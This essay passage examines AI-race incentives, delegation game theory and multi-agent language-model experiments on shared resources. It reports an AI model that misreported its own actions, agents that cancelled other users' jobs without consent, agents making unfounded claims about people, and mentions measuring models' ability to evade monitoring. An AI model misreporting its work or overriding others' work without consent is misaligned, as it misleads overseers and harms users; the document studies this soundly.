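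As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it or what would happen to a company that didn't. The communities that Ostrom studied had answers to the last two questions, and so did the governments that protected the ozone layer. It would also be difficult for rival developers to check each other's claims without giving away secrets.

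OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a better model has a lower score. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), because he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. In the model of the race, such information can increase the danger, but Pachocki hopes it will make an agreement easier.

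Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published its own scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons why this one isn't enough. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his argument in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of speed limits for AI"):

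- The score misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, when developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3, but on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability it gets 137 points and o3 gets 149. A limit based on prediction would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A company could change its training so that the score gets worse while the model stays just as capable.
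- A limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic has evidence that faulty exercises in that stage contributed to some recent incidents.

The third objection describes a familiar way for competition to survive an agreement. Governments that must tax companies at 15% can still attract them with subsidies, and the naval powers that limited battleships in 1922 went on to compete by building cruisers. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Using more measures makes a limit harder to get around, but also gives companies more to argue about before they agree on one.

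By 5 December 2026 the companies had announced no binding agreement. That supports premise 4 of the disempowerment argument only weakly, since the proposals were a few months old at most and the first American–Soviet limits on missiles took more than two decades. Premise 2, that each party prefers to match its rivals rather than hold back alone, needs qualifying because two of the leading companies did hold back alone, for weeks or months and at some loss to themselves. Both then asked for rules that would bind the others, as one would expect from companies that would accept a slower race but can't risk losing a fast one.

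Their requests are partly self-interested, because an agreement among the leaders to slow down could protect them from newcomers. OpenAI observes that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Laws against cartels exist partly for these reasons, and they may discourage even a well-meant agreement unless a government takes part.

The loss is also still mostly a risk. AI companies have grown rich from the race, and no company or state has yet lost the ability to govern itself because of it. Human executives also decided when to train and what to release, and the model that OpenAI shelved was not a faithful agent, since it misreported its own actions. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence of how the principals behave under competition, but not of whether faithful AI advisers would have helped the companies reach an agreement sooner.

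## Whether delegating to agents makes cooperation easier

The companies that called for common limits in 2026 still acted through human executives. Faithful AI negotiators might have reached an agreement sooner, or they might have competed harder on their companies' behalf. We can't determine which is more likely from game theory, but it shows what each outcome depends on. Which outcome is more likely matters for premise 4 of the disempowerment argument, that principals fail to make or enforce an agreement to hold back.

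### How much the future has to count

Davidson expects leaders to cooperate because they deal with each other again and again. For the two boards, a 50% chance of another round was enough, but that calculation ignored impatience. Let δ be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now, which is lower if a board is impatient or thinks the game may soon end. Keeping review is then worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and cheating 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so keeping it is at least as good if

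δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

So the next round must count for at least half as much as the present one. This assumes that each board immediately sees the other's move. If a board takes n rounds to notice cheating, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least 0.84 when cheating stays hidden for four rounds and 0.94 when it does for twelve. AI agents that watched rivals closely could therefore make cooperation easier. But a faithful agent is only barred from deceiving its own principal, and a capable one might be as good at hiding cheating from a rival as at detecting it.

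Faster responses also make cooperation easier. A board that values next year at 0.3 of this year will cheat if its rival can respond only once a year. If the rival can respond every month, the relevant δ is the twelfth root of 0.3, or about 0.90, and the board no longer gains by cheating.

Cooperation also unravels if both boards know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Even without a last round, the boards may settle into dropping review every time, because that is also an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that one must still explain how players come to coordinate on the cooperative outcome. Agents that can talk to each other should find it easier to coordinate, but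 they can't make up for their principals' impatience. If a board cares mainly about this quarter's results, a faithful AI will cheat on its behalf.

### Managers told to chase sales

Delegation can leave principals worse off even when their agents obey perfectly. John Vickers observed in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985) that a person may prefer the decisions of an agent whose preferences differ from their own. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed the idea in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), where owners choose how much their managers should care about revenue as well as profit.

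Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If they collude, they make 3 units each and earn 6 on every unit, for a profit of 18 each. If each manager instead maximises their own firm's profit, the firms make 4 units each and earn 16 each.

Now Firm A's owner tells its manager to treat every sale as worth 3 more than the profit it brings. The manager makes 6 units. Firm B's manager knows about the instruction and cuts output to 3, because making more would push the price down too far. The instruction to value sales as well as profit therefore raises Firm A's profit to 18, while Firm B earns only 9.

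Firm B's owner can do the same. When each owner has chosen the best instruction given the other's, both tell their managers to add 2.4 to the value of every sale. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. The table shows the firms' profits, with Firm A's first, when each owner either uses that instruction or leaves the manager to maximise profit.

| | Firm B's manager maximises profit | Firm B's manager chases sales |
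|---|---|---|
| Firm A's manager maximises profit | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Firm A's manager chases sales | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and delegation created it. If the owners could not have given their managers such instructions, each firm would have earned 16. But customers are better off because they pay 2.4 above cost instead of 4. Their consumer surplus rises by about 14, while the two owners together lose about 9. The outcome is therefore a collective-action failure for the owners but not for society as a whole. Outsiders would be more likely to lose if firms competed by dropping human oversight instead of by cutting prices.

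The direction of the effect depends on the market. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with somewhat different products compete on price, owners discourage their managers from pursuing sales. This raises prices, which benefits the owners at their customers' expense.

An aggressive instruction affects a rival only if the rival knows about it. Bloomfield, studying chief executives' pay, found signs that firms adjust their production when a rival discloses that it bases pay on revenue, but found no similar evidence for contracts that firms kept private.

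The rival must also believe that the instruction will last. In Vickers's example, a newcomer is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist doesn't fight, and after entry the monopolist earns more by not fighting. A manager known to fight regardless would keep the newcomer out, but only if the owner couldn't stop the fight. A company might therefore lock its AI's instructions so that rivals believe they will last. This reason for giving up control would not depend on the AI's speed or skill.

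Delegation also does not necessarily help firms keep an agreement over many rounds. Trombetta and a co-author (1998) modelled firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Delegation had no effect on cartel stability if the managers colluded, and could make a cartel less stable if the owners colluded in setting the managers' incentives.

### Lawyers whose reputations bind their clients

Parfit's two lawyers each put their own client first, and as a result both clients spent ten years in prison. Gilson and Mnookin (1994) argue in *Disputing Through Agents* that lawyers can also enable cooperation between clients who could not cooperate on their own.

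In their example, two people dispute how to divide $100. Each can either disclose all relevant information or hide the unfavourable part, which forces the other to spend $15 to uncover some of it. If both disclose, each ends up with $50, and if both hide, each ends up with $35. If only one hides, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15. Hiding is therefore better for each of them whatever the other does. Repeated dealings do little to encourage disclosure, since the two will probably never sue each other again and their lawsuit has a limited number of rounds.

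The clients' lawyers, however, will handle many more cases. A lawyer known for open dealing would damage that reputation by hiding evidence for one client, so hiring that lawyer is a believable promise to cooperate. In the model, both sides reveal their choice of lawyer before the case begins. A client who chose a cooperative lawyer can switch lawyers if the other side did not, so choosing one is never a disadvantage. If both clients choose cooperative lawyers, each gets $50.

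In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, Croson and Mnookin (1997) had people pick an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. One agent always cooperated, another never did, and a third followed whatever mixture the player specified. Two players with cooperative agents earned $5 each, and two with uncooperative ones earned $3 each. When players could see the other side's choice of agent and switch their own, they chose cooperative agents significantly more often than when they couldn't. The experiment guaranteed that a cooperative agent would stay cooperative, so it tested whether clients would hire one but not whether a real lawyer would resist pressure to cheat.

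Gilson and Mnookin worry that a client may persuade a previously cooperative lawyer to cheat, and that lawyers on both sides may prolong a fight for their own benefit. Only the second is disloyal to the client. Preventing the first requires the lawyer to refuse the client's order, so hiring a perfectly obedient lawyer would not credibly commit the client to cooperating. An AI agent could provide that commitment only if it held to what its principal wanted when choosing it, even after the principal had changed their mind. Whether such an agent is faithful depends on whether the principal's earlier or later wishes count.

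An AI developer might have a stronger reason than any lawyer to protect a reputation for cooperation, because the same model could represent millions of people. Gilson and Mnookin similarly suggest that law firms may hold a reputation more securely than individual lawyers do, though a firm's interests can differ from its members'. They expect cooperation to depend on the size of the legal market, the local legal culture, how lawyers earn their money and how complex the work is. They found cooperative patterns among some elite family lawyers in California, while many people thought commercial litigation had become more combative.

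Hiring an agent may itself be a prisoner's dilemma. Gilson and Mnookin cite early work by Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom on disputes that people could handle without a lawyer. A later version, *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, uses wage disputes in New Jersey to set out how to test whether each side hires a lawyer because it hopes to exploit the other and fears being exploited. People might pay for ever better AI negotiators for the same two reasons, and end up with the deals they would have made without them.

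### Agents that can read each other's code

A lawyer's reputation is indirect evidence of how the lawyer will behave, but the other side might be able to read a computer program's instructions directly. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines players who each submit a program that can read the other programs before it acts. In the boards' case, both could submit a program that keeps review if the other program is identical to it and drops review otherwise. Each board then gets 3. If one board submits anything else, the other board's program drops review, so the first board gets at most 2. Neither board gains by changing its program, even though they play only once.

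The method also works for groups. The ten users of the fishery could each submit a program that uses 5 units if all ten programs match and about 9.1 units if any differs. A user who stayed out would get 83 instead of the 250 each would get if everyone joined. The users needed an agreement like this, which really lapses if anyone refuses. It depends on a threat that would hurt the other nine to carry out, because they could get 123 each by going ahead without the tenth. A program can make that threat believable if its owner cannot change it afterwards.

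Even if the boards' programs could read each other's code, the boards would still have to bargain over which programs to submit, because such programs can sustain more than one result. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any achievable result that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. For the boards that payoff is 2. Both could still drop review, or Board B could always keep it while Board A drops it half the time, which gives Board A 3.5 and Board B only 2.

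Tennenholtz's rule is also fragile. As Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other copy defect against it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász and colleagues (2014) avoided this with programs that try to prove what their opponent will do. Such programs can cooperate without identical code, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

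One program of this kind searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is great enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Their argument uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, who showed that when a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both copies cooperate.

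Programs can also simulate each other before choosing. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever, but each can avoid this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise copying its opponent's simulated choice. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider such programs relatively robust because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, even if the opponents' code differs.

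In practice, an agent rarely sees all of another's code. It may be able to question another AI model without seeing its weights, or know only that the same company made them both. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program partial information about its opponent. In their computer experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation when more successful programs gradually became more common. If the programs learned nothing about their opponents, the game was the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

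These results make it more plausible that people can delegate cooperation, as Kosoy claims, but they concern programs much simpler than an AI model with billions of weights. The boards would also have to know that the code they had read was the code their rivals would run, and that no one could overrule it.

People already use simpler conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives as examples legal contracts, which bind each side only if the other is bound, and shops' promises to match competitors' prices. If every seller makes that promise, cutting prices wins no customers, so they can all charge what a monopolist would, which solves their collective-action problem at their customers' expense.

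### If bargaining became cheap

Many agreements never happen because finding the other parties, negotiating and enforcing the deal would cost more than the deal is worth. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap enough, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict without a regulator. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier thinks AI could make this practical by giving everyone a tireless personal negotiator. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks that enter the street. A truck's agent then pays the family and its neighbours or takes another route. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition against a factory that wants to pollute more.

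Others share part of this hope. Obadia (2026), in a programme document for the British research agency ARIA, imagines AI agents as "faithful representatives" that cheaply negotiate and verify agreements for people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), also expect transaction costs to fall dramatically, but they warn that agents that are each worth using may still produce a poor result for everyone. For instance, if an AI can write a tailored job application with almost no effort, each applicant has a reason to send more. Employers then receive so many that they find it harder to choose well. Lower transaction costs make conflict easier as well as cooperation, so the outcome depends partly on the rules of the market.

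Krier's bargains need rules too. Someone must decide whether the family has a right to clean air or the truck's operator has a right to use the street, since this determines who pays. Courts must enforce the agreements. Krier leaves both jobs to the state and accepts that bargaining between agents can't remove the threat from someone who wants to release a pathogen.

He also recognises that one resident could hold out for an absurd sum when a developer needs everyone's consent. He proposes a bargaining club in which residents privately state the least they would accept and software makes the developer a single offer. He says residents then do best by answering honestly, because everyone receives the same price and an inflated figure might prevent the deal.

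The resident whose stated price sets the common price can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one resident would accept 10 and another 30, and the developer would pay up to 100 in total. If both tell the truth, each gets 30, the higher of the two prices. If the second resident claims 45, each gets 45 and the developer still agrees to the total of 90. A faithful agent that knew the developer's limit would make the false claim. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they state, which would discourage exaggeration but would need an authority to collect the tax.

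### Private information and broken promises

Better rules cannot always remove exaggeration. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Neither knows what the item is worth to the other, and it is uncertain whether any trade would benefit both. No rules can then guarantee every worthwhile trade if both sides can walk away, can lie about their values and receive no outside subsidy.

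For example, suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, but even under the best possible rules, the two trade only if it is at least 25 higher. They complete 56% of worthwhile trades and lose about 16% of the possible gains. The calculation assumes that both bargain perfectly, so hiring more skilful agents would not recover the loss.

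AI might help in another way if it could prove what its principal would accept without revealing anything else. A principal who expected to profit from bluffing would not allow this. The theorem also does not apply when everyone knows that a particular deal is good for both sides, as when both boards know that 3 is better than 2. Two countries negotiating to slow an AI race are in a harder position, because each may exaggerate how much it would lose by slowing down.

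James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so there should be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. They may fail to agree on it because each side has private information about its strength or resolve, or because they can't commit to keeping the bargain.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. Country B would win today with a probability of 70%, so fighting now would give it 60 on average and Country A 20. Both would prefer a lasting peace in which Country B kept 65. But Country B's chance of winning will fall to 30% in a few years. Country A could then expect 60 from a war and would refuse less, leaving Country B with at most 40. If the territory yields little in the meantime, Country B does better to fight now. Honest advisers on both sides would confirm this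 reasoning. If Country A promised to let Country B keep 65, its faithful agent would break that promise later because doing so would be better for Country A.

The same problem can arise between a government and its people. Krier discusses what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem, the idea that citizens and rulers could bargain their way to good policies. It fails because no higher authority can enforce the rulers' promises. A government that still needs its people's work could promise them a permanent share of the wealth from AI, then break the promise once it no longer needed them. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records would discourage rulers from breaking such promises. These tools would expose a broken promise, but people would still need some power to punish it.

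### Checking the other side's agent

An AI that carried out an agreement whatever its principal later wanted could solve the commitment problem, but only if the other side could be sure the AI would do so. This runs into the verification problem from Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in which neither country will admit an inspecting AI that might pass on its secrets. The problem is circular because another AI would first have to inspect the inspector, and that AI would raise the same worry. Without inspections, the countries in his scenario fail to agree on training an AI together.

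The circle is easier to break if the inspector is simple. Two countries could jointly build a small program that people on both sides can check line by line, run it on an isolated computer and let it report only "yes" or "no". Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing why. Both methods need a precise statement to check, such as "this computer ran the program we agreed on". Nobody has turned "this AI will keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it" into something a small program could test.

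Countries could instead limit things they can observe, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they counted missile silos from space. To verify a cap on the number of AI chips in a data centre, each side would need to find the other's data centres and count the chips, but wouldn't need to trust the other's AI. An agreement to keep people in charge of decisions would be harder to verify because inspectors would have nothing as easy to count.

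## What happens when AI agents acting for different people share a resource

Game theory describes what competent agents would do, but the agents people now use are language models, which can misjudge a situation or fail to act. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of how groups of these agents behave. In one version, five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they fish and then talk, and the remaining fish double, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely.

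Smaller models emptied the lake in the first month, so each agent caught about 20 tons of fish instead of the 120 it would have caught over a year of restraint. GPT-4o, the best of fifteen models, sustained the shared resource for a full year in 53% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents not foreseeing how their catch would affect the group. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped.

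If fully competent agents, each still serving only its own principal, would have produced the same results, the group is in a collective-action failure that better agents won't fix. Otherwise, the agents made a mistake or failed to take the initiative. Faithful agents are competent by definition, so only collective-action failures directly support the claim that such agents could together disempower people. GovSim doesn't settle which kind of failure it shows, because once four agents are emptying the lake, the fifth gains little by holding back, whether the four are calculating or merely short-sighted.

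### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents on ordinary office and household work instead of a game. In 77 scenarios across four settings, users either shared a single AI agent or had one each, and their requests competed for a limited resource. In some teams, the separate agents could message each other. Depending on the setting, the experiments used up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

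In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers have overnight jobs that share a budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text. In one of its scenarios, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is only 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for tests that executives will use on Monday to decide on a launch. Viktor wants 54 million for ten experiments, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's routine checks need 72 million, and he lets his agent drop as many of them as necessary. Rosa's work needs 90 million and can wait until Friday.

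An easy solution is for Omar and Rosa to hold back their jobs, since all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's fit into 99 million tokens. But every job starts automatically, so if the agents do nothing, the budget runs out after about five hours, before any job finishes.

The researchers scored each group by the value of its finished jobs, as a percentage of the maximum the budget allowed. A single agent reached 64% on average with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. Teams that could communicate reached 30% and 12%, and teams that could not reached 7% and 2%.

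Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Lower scores in large teams were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

The rules let anyone cancel any job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times a run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Teams usually scored higher in runs where this happened, perhaps because some jobs had to be cut. But users whose jobs were stopped lost their share of the budget without being asked. An AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

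The table gives results for three of the settings, with Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second. In the merge queue, four developers each want a code change repaired and accepted before a release deadline, but they share one or two machines for the required tests. In the clinic, urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full, so someone has to move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who had it.

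| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages | One agent per user, with the strongest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Merge queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, fixed the token budget problem. The comparison with the single agent favors the lead, because the researchers told the lead to put tokens where they did the most good and told the single agent to do its best for everyone. In the merge queue, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority was enough, even without a lead. In the clinic, the agents needed firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information that arrived through another caller and finish the booking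 before ending the call.

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medicine. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The requesting user's agent had nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order had often not read the message yet. Blocking checkout until that agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents also made unfounded claims about people.

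Few of these failures look like social dilemmas between rivals. Rosa's agent could have cancelled her jobs with her approval. When Opus 5 agents in the clinic failed to get urgent patients seen in time, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving someone else's routine appointment, putting consideration for other patients ahead of their own patients' needs. Most of the fixes involved telling agents what to do or making them read their messages, without changing the users' aims.

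The experiments also don't establish that every user would be better off sharing an agent. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured the total value for the group, and a single agent can raise that total by dropping one user's work entirely. No user chose between a shared agent and a personal one, so the experiments didn't test whether each user would keep a personal agent whatever the others did and all of them would do worse as a result, which would be a collective-action failure.

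The inaction is a stronger challenge to critics of the disempowerment argument. Christiano and Shulman expect faithful AI to warn its principals and help them avoid a bad outcome. In the clinic scenarios where information arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts about an urgent patient in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. A faithful agent may therefore have the relevant information and still not act on it. Better instructions largely solved this in the clinic, where the researchers knew what the agents should have done. People slowly losing influence might not know what to tell their AI advisers to look for.

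### The same mistake in every agent

In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents choose between two roads every day. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so an even split takes everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents spread out fairly well and averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes.

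About 96% of the agents avoided the recommended road because they expected everyone else to take it, and so they crowded onto the other one. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, the busy road takes 95 minutes, while a single driver who switched would need only 26. Each agent on the busy road was therefore failing its own principal, because a competent agent would have switched. All ten groups were still stuck after 100 rounds, although the agents could see their own slow journeys in their records.

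The 50 agents were copies of one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so they tended to read the warning the same way. Claude Haiku and Gemini models also moved away from the recommended road, but they did not all settle on one road. Nor did GPT-5.4 mini when it could reason for longer. Average travel time fell when only some of the agents were warned. In groups of 20 where the agents without the warning received the previous day's travel times, the average was 71 minutes if no agents were warned, 65 if five were and 95 if all of them were.

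Given the same warning, groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split between the roads. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. In that situation, a person would have been better off driving without an AI adviser. This happened because the advisers judged poorly, not because they had a conflict of interest with the people they served.

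The same researchers found a similar problem with accurate information in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). In this study, agents submit jobs to two servers. One has recovered from a failure, but the official status report still lists it as down. In the main test, nine agents have one last chance before their deadline. The recovered server can take six jobs and the other can take two, so eight of the nine agents could finish.

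When agents saw a record of a successful job on the recovered server, those based on four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests there. Only six or slightly more jobs finished, and the other server stood idle. Each agent using the recovered server had a six in nine chance of success, but would have been certain to succeed at the idle one. Agents based on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server instead and finished about five jobs.

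The agents could not see each other's choices and had all received identical text, so they shared any strong preference. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction about how to use it, raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving every agent the same number did not produce this improvement. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents ignored the numbers and all kept choosing the recovered server. Variety among agents can therefore help even when it adds no information, but only if the agents respond to it.

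More elaborate agents may also crowd a resource more. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven very small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Mixing different models and letting them learn from their results increased overload when the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, and reduced it when there was more room. With room for only one, the most elaborate version overloaded the resource in about 92% of rounds.

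The simplest agents in Johnson's comparison decide by tossing a coin, weighted so that average demand equals capacity. If the resource had room for one agent out of seven, they would overload it in only about 26% of rounds. That is a demanding standard, because the weighting already sets how often each agent holds back. Johnson also stresses that some individual agents did very well while the system failed, winning 84% of rounds in the most crowded case. But staying away from an overloaded resource counted as a win, and most of those wins must have come that way. The agents that kept trying to get in would usually have scored better if they had stayed away too.

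Short-sightedness is harder to tell apart from a real dilemma. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents each manage the electricity of a user who has a surplus by day and needs more at night. They can store power, contribute to a shared reserve, cut consumption or draw on the reserve, which regrows fastest when it is half full. They cannot talk to each other. Whether they used GPT, Gemini or Grok models, the groups preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet the users' needs. When needs exceeded the fastest regrowth by 20%, the reserve averaged 39% to 58% below its half-full level.

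The outcome resembles Hardin's pasture, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if each valued the next round at 95% of the present one. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the AI agents did. The calculation covers only simple, fixed policies, and its equilibrium is approximate. Still, each agent was instructed to keep its own user supplied for as long as the run lasted, so the impatience seems to have come from the agents.

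### Selfish assistants in large groups

Current models behave much like the two boards' managers when they face the same incentives. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play single-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, with instructions to maximise their own points. Five almost always chose the selfish option, which was not a mistake given those instructions. The sixth, an older model called GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

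*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the disempowerment argument. The researchers simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed either a selfish or a cooperative strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini had written the strategies in advance as short programs. After each set of games, a user compared results with another user and was more likely to copy the other's choice of model and of a selfish or cooperative strategy if that choice had earned more.

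In the first game, each player has one point to keep or contribute to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and shares them equally. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A contributor gets back half of their point in a group of four but about 3% of it in a group of 64. In the second game, half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and in the third, the players harvest a resource that grows back. The table shows the total result after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

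| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish assistants, though the assistants had not misunderstood anyone. Users who began with cooperative assistants gave them up because selfish ones earned more, as premise 2 of the disempowerment argument predicts. Nearly everybody then did worse than a cooperative group would have done. Small groups did better partly because a group of only cooperators was more likely to form by chance, and its members then earned enough for others to copy them. This result, like the arithmetic of the shared fishery, supports Shulman's hopes for a world with only a few great powers.

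But the researchers chose games that reward selfishness and kept the players anonymous and unable to talk to each other, so some decline was to be expected. Real users also choose assistants for reasons other than earnings. The experiment is better evidence of how AI strategies fare under such incentives than of how often companies or states face them. Its users lost income, but they kept control because they could have gone back to cooperative assistants at any time.

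### Rules that restore cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues found that the models defected in single games, then added arrangements that people use to sustain cooperation. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the average result on a scale from 0% (everyone is selfish) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Players change partners and see records of their partners' past behaviour | 23–32% |
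| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round | 59% |
| Mediator | A third party acts for players who delegate to it, and its plan is public | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, although universal selfishness is still an equilibrium. The models handled some of them much better than others. More detailed records of partners' past behaviour made reputation less effective, so AI agents don't necessarily cooperate better when they have more information about each other. Mediators did well, perhaps because they make cooperation conditional in a simple way, much as Tennenholtz's programs do.

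Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. The result fell from 7% to 2% without repetition, mediators or contracts, and rose to at least 99% with any of them. The pressure that spread selfish assistants in the groups of 64 can therefore spread cooperative ones if the rules reward cooperation. This gives some support to Kosoy's view that people with aligned AI could use it to solve their cooperation problems. The models themselves proposed the contracts and voted on them, and they often mentioned self-interest in their reasoning.

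The difficulty is enforcement. Once the players had accepted a contract, the experiment carried out its payments automatically, and the mediator always did what it had announced. Companies can rely on courts to enforce their agreements, but rival states have nothing as dependable. The contracts' success bears mainly on half of premise 4. It suggests that AI agents could help principals make agreements, but it doesn't show that the agents could enforce them.

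Agreements are also harder when someone has to lose. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended GovSim so that five agents could write binding laws as short programs and vote on them. Laws could limit catches, move savings or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

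In a harder version, the lake shrank but could still just feed everyone if the agents saved early. Only 5% of runs succeeded, with or without laws. In the hardest version, the lake could not feed all five agents, and 2.5% of runs succeeded with laws and none without. The agents often proposed expelling someone so that the rest could eat, but they almost always voted the proposal down if a preview named who would be expelled. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, supported 85% of its own proposals that would expel another agent and 3% of those that would expel itself.

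In a separate test with eight models, Rehm changed only when an expulsion law would take effect. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim at once and 55% of the time when the removal would come only in a later crisis. Agents that negotiate for people might likewise accept terms whose harms are remote, and so commit those people to something they would have refused. The agents in the experiment acted only for themselves, so this is only a suggestion about how representatives would behave.

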